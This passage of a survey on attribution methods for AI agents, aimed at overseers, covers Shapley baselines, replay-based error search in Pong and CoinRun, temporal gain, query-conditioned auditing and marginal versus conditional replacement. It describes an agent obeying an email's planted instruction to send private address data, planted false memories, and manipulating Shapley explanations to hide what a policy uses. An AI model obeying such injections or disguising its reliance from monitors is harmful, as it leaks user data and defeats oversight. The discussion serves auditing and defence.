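Suppose that no later action changes when the van runs dry. Driving past the station then gets all the blame, whichever baseline the investigator picks, but the amount varies enormously:

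| Baseline policy at the filling station | Credit for driving on |
|---|---|
| The van's own policy, which drives on nine times out of ten | −3.5 |
| Always stop | −34.7 |
| Always drive on | 0 |

When the baseline is the van's own policy, the fatal decision looks minor because the replacement is usually the same decision. When the baseline never stops, no action in the episode gets any blame. Only the middle row matches the overseer's choice between driving on and stopping. None of the three baselines is wrong, so any reported credit should name the baseline it used.

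Li and colleagues show the same dependence in a game called DoorKey, where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal. The best route takes 13 steps. Against a baseline that acts at random, nearly every step gets similar credit, since one wrong move at any point can spoil the sequence. The credit tapers off after the door opens, because even a random agent may then reach the goal by chance. Against a second baseline, which walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit, because this baseline would have taken them anyway. The credit goes instead to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room.

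Picking up the key earned no immediate reward, but under both baselines it gets about as much credit as opening the door five steps later. The method can credit steps whose effects are delayed, provided someone can run the replays.

### Two blackouts in a game of Pong

*Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, May 2026) applies this approach to failures. A world model is a simulator, often learned from data, in which an agent can train before acting in the real world. If the agent then does worse in the real world, some difference between the world model and the real world must be responsible, though most differences may be harmless. Here the players are the time steps. A replay can keep what really happened at a step or substitute what the world model would have produced, and each step's credit is its share of the lost return.

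In the main example, a trained agent plays Pong and normally wins with the full 21 points. In the altered game, the screen goes black for the agent at a few random steps, and it scores only 15. There are 15 blackouts, according to the main text, and just two of them matter, at steps 536 and 1311. The agent recovers from the others within a few paddle moves. (The appendix counts two harmful and eight harmless blackouts in what appears to be the same game.)

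The loss from the blackout at step 536 doesn't show in the score until step 600. By then, all four frames in the network's input come from after the blackout. A saliency map or SHAP plot for step 600 therefore can't assign any importance to the blackout, however accurate the method is. An overseer who looked through all the earlier steps would find a black screen at each blackout and nothing to show which two led to losses.

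Scoring some 1,800 steps separately would take a huge number of replays, so Li and colleagues search by halves. They treat each half of the episode as a single player and compute its credit. If a half has no effect on the return, they discard it. They split whatever remains and repeat, until they are down to single steps. For an episode of 1,750 steps this takes 11 rounds. They compare this recursive method with a "flat" one that scores every step in a single round, and with versions of SHAP and LIME. (LIME explains a model by fitting a simple weighted sum to its outputs around one input.)

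Each ranking is tested by removing its top-ranked blackouts, playing the game again and measuring what percentage of the lost return comes back. The table gives this percentage, with the average number of rollouts needed in brackets. The number in brackets is omitted where fewer than three of ten attempts succeeded within 5,000 rollouts.

| Length of episode | Recursive | Flat | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
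| 100 steps | 100% (28) | 100% (750) | 100% (1,020) | 0% |
| 300 steps | 100% (34) | 100% (4,200) | 20% | 0% |
| 500 steps | 100% (132) | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 steps | 100% (148) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3,000 steps | 100% (156) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The spread of the results suggests that each attempt recovered either everything or nothing, so 10% means that one attempt in ten succeeded.

We can learn little from these figures about SHAP as people normally run it on a policy. According to the appendix, SHAP and LIME scored time steps here, not pixels. Their input was a list with a one or a zero for each time step. A one meant no error at that step, and a zero meant that a new random draw decided whether an error occurred. The policy then played the game again. So both methods ran the agent to the end of the episode and measured the return, which ordinary SHAP never does. Their disadvantage was that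 they didn't repeat the chance events of the recorded game.

The recursive method's perfect record in Pong is also less impressive than it looks. Nobody knew in advance how many blackouts were harmful, so Li and colleagues removed blackouts in the order the recursive method ranked them until the score returned to normal, then gave every method that same number of removals. This made the recursive method almost certain to succeed. The small number of removals needed is more informative. One was enough for episodes of up to 1,000 steps, and two were enough for 3,000.

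### Planted errors and longer episodes

Li and colleagues planted all the errors themselves. They used an unmodified game in place of a trained world model and a modified copy in place of the real world. This is a sensible start because it shows whether a method can find errors whose positions are known, but real differences between a simulator and the world are unlikely to be so clear-cut.

Two further tests used CoinRun, a platform game. In one, collecting a coin subtracted 10 points instead of adding 10, though the coin looked the same. In the other, a gust of wind pushed the agent back on about 70% of its jumps. The recursive method recovered the whole loss at every length up to 1,000 steps, using 28 to 276 rollouts. In the coin test, the flat method and SHAP performed almost identically. At 300 steps, the flat method needed 3,800 rollouts and SHAP needed 3,950, compared with 34 for the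 recursive method. At 500 steps, the flat method and SHAP both failed completely. The coin had the same effect every time, so drawing new chance events did not put SHAP at a disadvantage. In the wind test, where chance mattered, the flat method succeeded in 90% of attempts at 300 steps and SHAP in 50%. Repeating the recorded chance events seems to help, but searching by halves accounts for most of the reduction in rollouts.

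The wind test also has an unexplained discrepancy. According to the appendix, only two of ten failed jumps were responsible for the loss at 1,000 steps, but a figure caption gives the number of removed jumps as nine. Removing nine of the ten failed jumps would make the test very weak.

The third experiment extended the episodes to a million steps. A hand-written policy walked in circles around a small room before going to the goal, and the experimenters subtracted 0.1 points at one, two or five random steps. The recursive method found every penalty. It needs at most 2,000 rollouts for a million steps, with up to 100 in each of 20 rounds. The flat method needed more than 100,000 rollouts to find five penalties in just 500 steps. But each penalty lowered the return at the step where it occurred and had no later effects. The experiment shows that the search scales well, but it doesn't test whether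 the method can trace a delayed consequence over a million steps.

### Many causes, and causes that cancel out

Searching by halves works only if there are few causes, because the number of replays can double with each additional cause. A related problem appears in the Combinatorial Lock, a training test by Li and colleagues in which an agent must make up to 25 correct choices in a row. Replacing almost any of them ruins the result, so most replays return nothing and the estimates become noisy. Their agent still did much better than the alternatives, whose success rates had all collapsed by 15 choices, but its success rate also fell as the chain grew.

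The search also requires the causes to push the return in the same direction. Suppose that one blackout loses the agent a point and another, in the same half of the game, wins it a point. Replacing the whole half leaves the score unchanged, so the search discards both blackouts. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely, since systematic errors in a world model usually hurt an agent that has trained in it. They also suggest a second search that uses the absolute value of the change in return, but that wouldn't help here because the change from replacing the whole half is zero.

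Discarding a half is simple in these games because the emulator reproduces every event exactly. In the experiments, the threshold for discarding a half was an effect of one ten-billionth of a point per step. With a noisy simulator, hardly any half would have an effect that small, and the experimenters would have to decide how large an effect to ignore.

### Which input mattered, and when

In robot tasks, the same input may be vital at one stage and useless at another. Kim and Park (2026), in *IMPACT-VLA*, studied a policy that controls a robot arm using two cameras, the arm's own position readings and a written instruction. They divided a successful run of each task into three to six phases, at points where the arm's movements changed. They treated each combination of an input and a phase as a player, for example "wrist camera, phase two". To remove a player, they replaced that input during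 that phase with an average image, average position readings or an empty instruction. They then let the run continue to its end and recorded whether the robot succeeded.

They call this closed-loop attribution because the altered input changes the robot's movements, which change what its cameras see next. On 30 simulated tasks, they compared it with a method that measures only how much the robot's immediate action changes, which is close to what perturbation saliency does. The deletion test removes the one to five top-ranked players and measures how much success the robot loses. The insertion test keeps only those players and measures how much success the robot retains. Higher scores are better in both tests, and the square brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

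| Method | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-loop attribution | 0.810 [0.746, 0.861] | 0.104 [0.050, 0.163] |
| Closed-loop attribution within one phase at a time | 0.796 [0.743, 0.846] | 0.082 [0.035, 0.144] |
| Removing one player at a time and rerunning the task | 0.780 [0.697, 0.851] | 0.017 [0.002, 0.035] |
| Change in the immediate action | 0.670 [0.548, 0.777] | 0.030 [0.002, 0.062] |
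| Random ranking | 0.278 [0.228, 0.325] | 0.005 [0.001, 0.009] |

When Kim and Park compared the methods task by task, closed-loop attribution beat immediate sensitivity in both tests. Immediate sensitivity still did far better than a random ranking at deletion, so it is somewhat useful as a guide to what the robot needs. Removing one player at a time and rerunning the task scored 0.780, which suggests that most of the improvement in deletion came from following the task to its end and that Shapley values added little. Treating all phases as one game also brought no clear gain. Insertion scores were low for every method because the robot can rarely finish a task with only five of its 12 to 24 players intact.

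In 25 of the 30 tasks, the most important input changed at least once between neighbouring phases. In one group of tasks, the written instruction mattered most at the start, and the wrist camera and position readings became more important later. Giving each input a single importance score for the whole task would not show these shifts.

Later inputs can also make up for the loss of earlier ones. Kim and Park studied pairs of inputs that seemed to overlap, and found that removing the earlier input raised the later one's contribution to success from 0.025 to 0.082. Part of that rise is a selection effect, because they chose pairs in which the later input contributed more when the earlier one was missing. New runs on 38 selected pairs still showed the overlap, though it was weaker and less consistent than the effect in pairs that reinforced each other. An input can therefore look unimportant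 because the robot has another chance to get the same information.

These results all cover one policy in simulation, and each task's phases come from a single successful run. Kim and Park leave failed runs for future work, although an overseer would presumably learn more from them.

### Asking a language model for the causes

Replaying an episode requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state. The Pong experiments used functions that save and restore the whole game, but a real road or customer can't be restored this way. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (Corcoll, Wei and Gilligan-Lee, 2026) avoids replays by using what it calls Explanatory World Models. A language model reads the record of an episode, identifies the earlier events that best explain an outcome, and gives each a weight. The method then moves the reward from the outcome to those events in proportion to their weights. If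 two events have weights of 0.9 and 0.6, the first gets three-fifths of the reward and the second gets two-fifths.

The procedure can repeat, because a cause may have causes of its own. In one episode of Crafter, a survival game, the agent received a reward of 4 at the end for collecting wood, making a wooden sword and mining stone. The first round moved the reward back to those three achievements. The second moved part of it further back, to placing a table and making a pickaxe, which the later achievements depended on. The total remained 4.

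This helped agents learn from delayed rewards. When the only reward came at the end of a Crafter episode of up to 1,000 steps, agents trained this way earned about twice as much as agents trained with LaRe, another method that uses a language model to assign credit. In WordCraft, a game about combining items to make new ones, Corcoll and colleagues also gave agents the true recipes as an explanation. On the harder version of the game, the language model's explanations led to almost the same return as the true ones, which is good evidence that the model had found most of the real dependencies.

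But nobody tests a particular explanation by changing the event and checking whether the outcome changes. The language model generates plausible causes from general knowledge, which could include or suggest the rules of both games, such as needing a pickaxe to mine stone. For the van's empty tank, it would probably give the correct cause, the decision to pass the last filling station. Pong is harder because nothing about the blackout at step 536 makes it a more plausible cause than the harmless blackouts. A fluent explanation could easily name the wrong one, and the reader couldn't tell without a replay.

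Assigning credit also requires an outcome to divide among the steps, whether the credits come from replays or from a language model. At the filling station, step twenty hasn't happened yet. A simulator can run the policy forward to produce an outcome, but the credits then describe the simulated trip. If the simulator underestimates how much fuel the van uses, the simulated van may reach the next station, and there will be no empty tank to explain.

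## Which earlier inputs led to the present action

The inputs that led the van to propose "drive on" at the filling station are all in the past, so an overseer can search for them by working backwards from the proposed action. Some may be much older than the current observation. They can still affect the action through the agent's memory, the text in a language model's input, or a change the agent made to the world.

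*When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni et al., 2023) distinguishes this kind of delay from delayed reward. A policy's memory length is the smallest number of recent observations that is enough to determine its choice. The credit assignment length is the number of steps before the best action starts to earn more than the alternatives. The van has a memory length of 1, because its state already includes everything relevant, and a credit assignment length of 20. In the Passive T-Maze, a test task designed for the paper, the memory length is the whole episode and the credit assignment length is 1. Some of the paper's agents solved it with memory lengths of up to 1,500 steps.

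### A sign at step one, a turn at step fifty

Suppose an agent walks down a long corridor. At step one it sees a sign pointing left or right, which then passes out of view. Every later view is the same until step fifty, when the agent reaches a junction and turns the way the sign pointed. In this run, it turns right.

At step fifty, the agent observes the junction. If we replace this observation with a view of the corridor and leave the agent's memory unchanged, the probability of turning right falls from 1 to 0, so the junction gets the full score of 1. The sign gets no score because it isn't part of the observation.

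To include the sign, we have to treat it as a second player and hide it at step one, by showing the agent a random sign and letting its memory develop from there:

| What the agent gets to see | Probability of turning right |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Sign only | 0 |
| Junction only | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 |

The Shapley values are 0.75 for the junction and 0.25 for the sign. The junction's larger share makes sense if the question is why the agent turned at this step instead of walking on. But if someone already knows that the agent has to turn and asks why it went right, the sign is the relevant input.

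### Scoring the memory

Many policies with memory are recurrent networks, which carry a list of numbers called a hidden state from each step to the next. *TimeSHAP* (2020), a version of SHAP for recurrent models, alters the whole sequence of inputs, as in the table above, so that separate events can get their own scores. If SHAP treated the hidden state as one more input, the whole past would get a single score. In the maze, that score would show that memory mattered at step fifty, but not that the memory was of a sign.

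Greydanus and colleagues tried something similar to the single score on their Atari agents. They shrank the memory vector by 1% and measured how much the action scores changed. In Pong and Breakout, memory seemed to matter most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary and acknowledge that the policy may simply be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Gradients can also reach back through the hidden state to earlier observations. Lafuente-Mercado, Rus and Rusch (2025), in *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range*, use them to compute how far back a policy looks on average. They tested this measure on tasks where the agent has to repeat what it saw exactly $k$ steps ago. It rose with $k$, but for $k = 1$ it was between 8 and 12 steps, depending on the network type. The formula may explain much of this error, because it averages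 an observation's influence over all later actions but measures the distance from the observation to the end of the window. For a perfect agent with $k = 1$ and a window of 50 steps, the formula gives about 10.9 steps.

The number seems to work as a generous upper limit. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked this by running agents with shortened histories. For $k = 10$, they estimated 16.6 steps. An agent whose memory they rebuilt from a window of that length scored 0.98 out of 1, but with half the window it scored 0.05. This is good evidence of how much history the agent needs, but it doesn't identify which observation mattered.

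### Passing a change through copies of one step

Past inputs can also act through the world. Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, trace such effects with a structural causal model, which gives each variable as a function of its direct causes plus a noise term. Their method works as follows:

1. Someone supplies a causal graph, which lists the variables that directly affect each variable.
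2. A network or a regression learns the functions from recorded runs of the agent.
3. Subtracting each function's prediction from the recorded value gives the noise in the case under study.
4. The method changes one feature slightly, keeps the noise fixed, and recalculates everything downstream, including the action.
5. The feature's importance is the size of the change in the action divided by the size of the change in the feature.

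Chaining copies of the one-step model extends the attribution to earlier steps, because a change at an early step passes through every copy until it reaches the present action.

In their irrigation example, a policy decides how much to water a crop each day from humidity $H$, crop weight $C$ and radiation $D$. Rain $P$ is not one of its inputs, but it affects humidity:

$$H_t = 0.3\,H_{t-1} + 0.7\,P_t, \qquad I_t = \frac{(D_t^2 - 0.4\,H_t)(1.6\,C_t + 0.2)}{0.6}$$

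On a day with $H = 0.12$, $C = 0.44$ and $D = 0.70$, the policy supplies 0.67 units of water. A saliency map can score only the three inputs, and for humidity the derivative is about −0.60. The causal model can also score the rain. An extra 0.1 of rain today raises humidity by 0.07 and cuts irrigation by about 0.042. The same rain yesterday would have raised today's humidity by only 0.021 and cut today's irrigation by about 0.013. (Both figures leave out a small further effect through the crop's weight, which the method also includes.)

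Whether an explanation should include such indirect effects depends on its purpose. In another example, a car's policy brakes according to its distance from an obstacle and ignores its distance from the start. A saliency map gives the distance from the start a score of zero, while the causal method gives both distances the same importance, because a car that has travelled further is also closer to the obstacle. The causal score is correct if an engineer wants to know what would happen if the car were somewhere else, but zero is correct if the engineer wants to know whether a faulty reading of the distance from the start could affect the brakes.

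Wang and colleagues use Blackjack to test effects over several steps. The noise is the random draw of cards, so holding it constant means dealing the same cards again. For the agent's fourth decision, its hand was about equally important at every earlier step, because an extra point at any of those steps usually remains in the hand. Each score measures a total effect rather than a share, so adding the scores over four steps would count the same point four times.

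The Blackjack scores also measure changes in the Q-value, because one extra point rarely changes the choice between drawing a card and stopping. The scores therefore explain the predicted return, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can be high for a feature that has no effect on the policy's choice.

The method depends on the causal graph. Wang and colleagues assume that the graph is known, that noise is added to each function, and that the same functions hold at every step. They suggest that algorithms could infer the graph from data, but expect difficulty with images, which have too many interacting variables. A graph for the maze would have to include the agent's memory as a variable to have a path from the sign to the turn. Any error in the learned functions also passes through every copy, so the scores for distant steps are presumably the least reliable.

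### Agents whose input is a written record

At every step, a language-model agent typically receives the record of its task so far, including instructions, messages, tool results and its own earlier output. If the sign in the maze were a message, it would still be in the input at step fifty, and an attribution method could score it directly.

Some agents also store memories between tasks. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of how to trace agents' actions to their evidence, warns that an attacker who plants a false memory can influence actions in later sessions. It recommends logging where each retrieved memory came from and which actions followed from it. Without that log, an overseer can use attribution to find the memory that influenced an action, but not the source of that memory.

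Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, propose a score called temporal gain. It takes the final action $a_T$ as given and reveals the record to the model one component at a time, where a component is a message, a tool result or a piece of the agent's reasoning. The gain of component $i$ is the resulting change in the log-likelihood of the action:

$$g_i = \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_i) - \log p(a_T \mid C_1, \dots, C_{i-1})$$

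A second stage ranks the sentences in the components with the highest gains by importance. Each sentence's score is the sum of how much the log-likelihood drops without it and how well it supports the action by itself. In one test case, a user asked an agent to read an email that contained an instruction to send private address data to an outsider, and the agent obeyed the instruction. The tool result containing the email had the highest gain, and the planted instruction was the top-ranked sentence.

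Now suppose that the agent had read two emails with the same planted instruction. The probability of sending the data is 0.01 with neither email in the record and 0.90 with either or both:

| Method | First email | Second email |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal gain | $\ln(0.90/0.01) = 4.50$ | 0 |
| Removing one email at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value of the log-likelihood | 2.25 | 2.25 |

Temporal gain assigns all the credit to the first email because it came first. If an overseer deleted that email and let the agent continue, the agent would be just as likely to send the data. Leave-one-out, which removes one email at a time, suggests that neither email mattered.

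Repeated information is a practical problem in long documents too. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) reports that a model can still give the same answer when experimenters mask one copy of a fact, because it can use another copy. The paper also tested ContextCite, which removes random parts of the text and fits a weighted sum to the results. ContextCite split the credit among the copies, which together got about as much as a single passage would have.

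Temporal gain has the opposite problem when two inputs matter only in combination. Suppose the agent in the maze has a 0.001 chance of turning right anywhere in the corridor, whatever the sign showed. Revealing the sign then doesn't change that chance, but reaching the junction raises it from 0.001 to 1. The junction gets a gain of 6.9 and the sign gets 0, even though the sign was already in the record.

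The evidence in favour of temporal gain is thin. Qian, Wang and colleagues built eight cases and had five people mark the sentences most likely to have contributed to each action. The team's sentence scores ranked a marked sentence first 94% of the time, compared with 81% for leave-one-out. These percentages look like 15 and 13 out of 16, a difference of two. The comparison also covers only the second stage, which scores sentences within components that temporal gain had already selected.

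*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested the first stage on a much larger set of 1,349 recorded tasks. Temporal gain ranked the labelled cause first in 37% of them and leave-one-out in 54%. Temporal gain did better than leave-one-out on ordinary actions that served the user's request (62% against 37%), but much worse on refusals (15% against 70%). Both methods did worse when the cause was further back. For unsafe actions, leave-one-out fell from 85% when the cause came immediately before the action to 37% when it came earlier, and temporal gain fell from 41% to 30%.

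### Different questions about the same action

In the maze example, "why turn now?" and "why right?" seemed to have different answers. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) makes a plain-language question an input to the task, along with the record and the action. The system must return the source, which is the step where the relevant information or instruction first took effect, and the later steps that carried it to the action.

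One example is an airline agent that cancels a reservation. The rule that allowed the cancellation came from a passage in the airline's policy, and the reservation number came from the user's request. Which source should rank first depends on whether the question is about the rule or the number, so no single ranking of important steps works for both.

Liu and colleagues' benchmark has 1,396 questions of four types. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the correct source for 60.4% of questions, GPT-4.1 for 57.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 55.6%. These were no longer the strongest models when the results appeared. Their system reached 64.5%. It uses three small models to compute gradient saliency, differentiating each model's preference for the recorded action over an alternative chosen to fit the question. It then gives extra weight to words related to the question. When the three models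 identify different sources, a fourth selects from their top candidates.

| Question about the action | Liu and colleagues' system | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Which rule governed it? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Where did a value in it come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| How did an earlier failure lead to it? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| What led to this unsafe action? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

The last row is encouraging for oversight, although the unsafe actions come from a test suite built around planted instructions, which may be easier to find than subtler causes. The result for values is weak mainly because the system chose later mentions of the right information, which account for nearly three-quarters of its errors on questions about where a value came from. In one case, a customer asked an agent to look up a new address in past orders. The postcode first appeared in a tool result at step 12, and the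 agent used it to change an order at step 17 and the customer's account at step 18. When asked where the postcode in the last action came from, the system chose step 17 instead of step 12.

Liu and colleagues also kept the record and the action fixed and changed only the question. Their score was the average of one divided by the correct source's rank, which is 1 if the source always comes first. It was 0.67 with the original question, 0.51 with a vague one and 0.36 with a question about a different aspect of the action. The rankings for that last question scored 0.70 when judged against its own correct source, so the system was responding to the question.

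Even a precise question can have more than one plausible answer, and human reviewers flagged 17.6% of the benchmark's sources for this reason. In one case, an agent looked up a customer by email address, found nothing, and tried again with a second address the customer provided. The official source of the second attempt is the first lookup, but the error message or the customer's correction seems at least as good an answer. This ambiguity may partly explain the low scores on questions about failures.

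### Checking by running the agent again

Neither *The Why Behind the Action* nor the query-conditioned benchmark checks its attributions by rerunning the agent. Qian, Wang and colleagues recalculate the likelihood of the recorded action after removing parts of the record. Liu and colleagues compare their results with labels that a language model drafted and people reviewed. They state that their traces describe the visible record, not the causes inside the acting model. Some small models that were worse at reproducing the agent's actions were better at finding the labelled sources. High scores therefore mean agreement with a careful reader of the record, who could still be wrong about what caused the agent's action.

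Researchers who study failures rerun agents. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, keeps the record up to a chosen step, has the agent choose that step again, and lets it continue many times to see how often the bad outcome recurs. Choosing an early, harmless step again also changes everything after it, so the step can look influential when it isn't. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which a new choice still makes a clear difference. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces a step with a specific alternative and reruns the rest. Such tests need safe copies of the agent's tools, so that reruns don't repeat real actions such as issuing a refund.

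Checking a proposed action can be simpler. An overseer's software could edit the record and sample the model's next action many times without carrying any out. In the example with two malicious emails, deleting either one would leave the probability of sending the data at 0.90, while deleting both would lower it to 0.01. These results would resolve the ambiguity in the table's scores.

However, deleting something once may not remove its influence. *Thought Branches* (2025), a study of written reasoning by language models, found that an idea often reappears after researchers remove the sentence that expressed it. The rest of the record can also contain traces of whatever the overseer deletes. If the agent has already summarised the malicious email, removing only the email leaves a summary of a message that is no longer in the record, and the model's response to such a record may be weak evidence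 of what it would do with a real one.

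## Counterfactual states that cannot occur

A counterfactual state is one that did not occur, which someone constructs to find out what the policy would have done in it. An example is a record that contains a summary of an email but not the email. Any method that hides or changes an input depends on such states, and they can fail in three ways.

Some counterfactual states are impossible because their features contradict each other. The edited record is one example. Another is a Pong frame with a blurred ball, because the game always draws the ball with sharp edges.

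Other counterfactual states are possible but can't be reached from the present state. Suppose a van has just passed the last filling station with a third of a tank. If it had stopped to refuel, it could have been at the same spot with a full tank, but it can no longer reach that state. Before the station, it still could have, but a policy that always drives on would never have taken it there.

A counterfactual state can also differ from the original in more than the feature of interest. To test whether the fuel level matters, an engineer might substitute a state from another trip, when the tank was full. If the van was late in the original state but on time in the substitute, the policy could choose a different action because of either the fuel or the schedule.

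### Why sequential tasks make this worse

Models that make single predictions have the same problem. Changing a flat's age to two years while leaving its district as the medieval old town may describe a flat that doesn't exist. In sequential tasks the features constrain each other more tightly, because each state follows from the one before. The van burns fuel as it moves, so its fuel level and position can't vary independently. Game-playing networks often receive several frames at once, and the ball's position in one frame limits where it can be in the next, so moving the ball in only one frame makes it appear to jump.

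The states an agent meets also depend on its policy. A van that refuels whenever its tank is half empty will have no recorded states with a low tank, although such states are physically possible. Beechey and colleagues therefore draw hidden features from the policy's steady-state distribution, which gives the share of time the agent spends in each state. If retraining changes which states the agent visits, the scores for an old state can change even though the policy still acts the same way there.

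A supervised model's training data show which inputs are realistic. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) points out that reinforcement learning has no natural equivalent of this data, so even deciding which states are realistic takes extra work.

### Two ways to fill in a hidden feature

The road-sign car visits its two junctions equally often, and their signs read (right, 10) and (left, 2). Suppose the car's policy uses only the arrow and ignores the distance.

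Marginal replacement, the default in the SHAP software, keeps the visible features as they are and draws the hidden ones from the background distribution, whatever the visible features show. With $\bar C$ for the hidden features, the characteristic function is

$$v_{\text{marg}}(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi(a \mid s_C, S_{\bar C})\big]$$

Conditional replacement, which the behaviour scores of Beechey and colleagues use, draws only from states that match the visible features. At the first junction, the two methods give these probabilities of turning right:

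| Visible features | Signs queried (marginal) | Probability | Signs queried (conditional) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (right, 10), (left, 2) | 0.5 | (right, 10), (left, 2) | 0.5 |
| Arrow | (right, 10), (right, 2) | 1 | (right, 10) | 1 |
| Distance | (right, 10), (left, 10) | 0.5 | (right, 10) | 1 |
| Both | (right, 10) | 1 | (right, 10) | 1 |

Marginal replacement gives the arrow a score of $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1-0.5)+(1-0.5)] = 0.5$ and the distance a score of 0. These scores correctly reflect that the policy doesn't use the distance, but computing them requires running the policy on two signs that don't exist, (right, 2) and (left, 10). Conditional replacement uses only real signs, but it gives each feature $\tfrac{1}{2}[(1-0.5)+(1-1)] = 0.25$, so half the credit goes to the unused distance.

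### Scores that depend on imaginary signs

The imaginary signs did no harm here because we assumed that the policy follows the arrow everywhere. A trained network might do anything at a sign it has never seen. Let $p$ be its probability of turning right at (right, 2) and $q$ its probability of turning right at (left, 10). If it still drives correctly at both real junctions, its marginal scores at the first junction are

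$$\phi_{\text{arrow}} = \frac{1 + p - q}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{distance}} = \frac{1 - p + q}{4}$$

| What the network does | $p$ | $q$ | Arrow | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the arrow | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Goes by the distance | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Turns right only at (right, 10) | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Turns left only at (left, 2) | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All four networks drive identically on the real road, so training there gives no reason to prefer one over another. Their marginal scores differ only because of what they do at signs that don't exist. Conditional replacement gives both features a score of 0.25 in all four networks, so its scores don't distinguish the networks. That becomes a serious weakness if a new junction opens with a sign that reads (right, 2), because the networks will behave differently there.

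Marginal scores can also be manipulated because they depend on unrealistic inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an experiment in which Slack and colleagues manipulated a model's Shapley explanations by training a new model that differed from the original only on unrealistic inputs. A developer could presumably do the same to hide what a policy relies on, and watching the agent drive would not reveal the manipulation.

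### The arguments for each choice

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional replacement and used marginal replacement as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued that marginal replacement is the correct choice. They distinguish a feature of the real world from the number fed into the model. Changing that number by hand leaves the other inputs as they were, so the distribution used to average over those inputs should not depend on it.

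Their argument has largely prevailed in practice. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) reports that marginal replacement dominates recent work.

Researchers who study agents often prefer conditional replacement. Qian and colleagues chose it for their game-playing agents because masking features can produce states unlike any the policy has encountered. Beechey and colleagues argue that a policy's response to an undefined state has no clear meaning. They also prove that the conditional average is closer to the original policy, in mean squared error, than any other policy that uses only the visible features. Conditional replacement gives credit to ignored features, but they reply that a neural network tends to use every input to some degree, so few features are truly irrelevant. That reply is only partly convincing, because if a network barely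 uses the distance, the score for distance should be near zero, but conditional replacement would still give it about 0.25.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly the change from setting that feature to its average. It still illustrates the point that applicants need to know what the bank's model actually uses.

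In a second test, Chen and colleagues simulated patients' drug responses that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 because their model used only a few genes from each group of related ones, and conditional replacement spread the credit across the group. In a third test, conditional replacement gave importance to body mass index in a mortality model that didn't use it as an input. That would be misleading in an account of how the model works, but it could help an auditor who suspects that a model is using a stand-in for a forbidden feature.

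Conditional replacement also has a practical problem, because it needs other states that match the visible features. If the van's gauges are precise, there may be no other recorded state with exactly the same fuel level, or with exactly the same speed. Any single feature then identifies the present state, and the four features share the total of 0.3 equally, at 0.075 each, whatever the policy does with them. Avoiding this requires a model that generates similar states. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) offers two techniques, one that learns to fill in realistic values and one that learns the characteristic function directly. With either technique, the scores depend on a second model, which can make its own mistakes.

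An overseer who suspects a faulty fuel gauge wants to know how the policy would respond if that reading alone were different, and marginal replacement comes closer to answering that. Conditional replacement is better for someone who wants to know how much a reading reveals about what the agent will do. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports Shapley scores name the version used. That seems the least an overseer should expect, since two versions can disagree about the same decision.

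### Testing saliency maps by changing the game

Saliency maps rely on altered inputs as well, and people often draw much larger conclusions from them than a change in a few pixels can support. The main test of those conclusions for agents comes from Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. They divide changes to a game's screen into three classes, defined in relation to some concept of interest, such as a tunnel through a wall of bricks:

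| Class of intervention | Pixels | State of the game | Concept of interest | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Change | Stays the same | Stays the same | Blurring a patch of the screen |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Changes | Stays the same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Change | Changes | Changes | Moving the player somewhere else |

In causal modelling, a "fat-hand" intervention changes more than intended. Most saliency methods distort images in ways that the game would never render.

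Atrey and colleagues first reviewed 90 papers that cited a saliency method and found 11 that drew conclusions about an agent from its maps, with 46 claims between them. In all 46, researchers took bright areas to be what the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only three claims were tested further. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, which would be hard to refute by experiment. The untested claims include the conclusion by Greydanus and colleagues that their Pong agent exploited a predictable opponent.

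A further check can take little work, as one of the three tested claims shows. A team had concluded from visualisations that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned that it needed to surface for air. They then ran the agent several times and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

For their own experiments, Atrey and colleagues used a version of Atari games that they could edit, so every altered frame was one the game could draw. They trained agents on two games and made gradient maps, blur-based perturbation maps, and object maps for each. Object maps are made by masking a whole object and measuring the change in Q-values.

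#### The tunnel in Breakout

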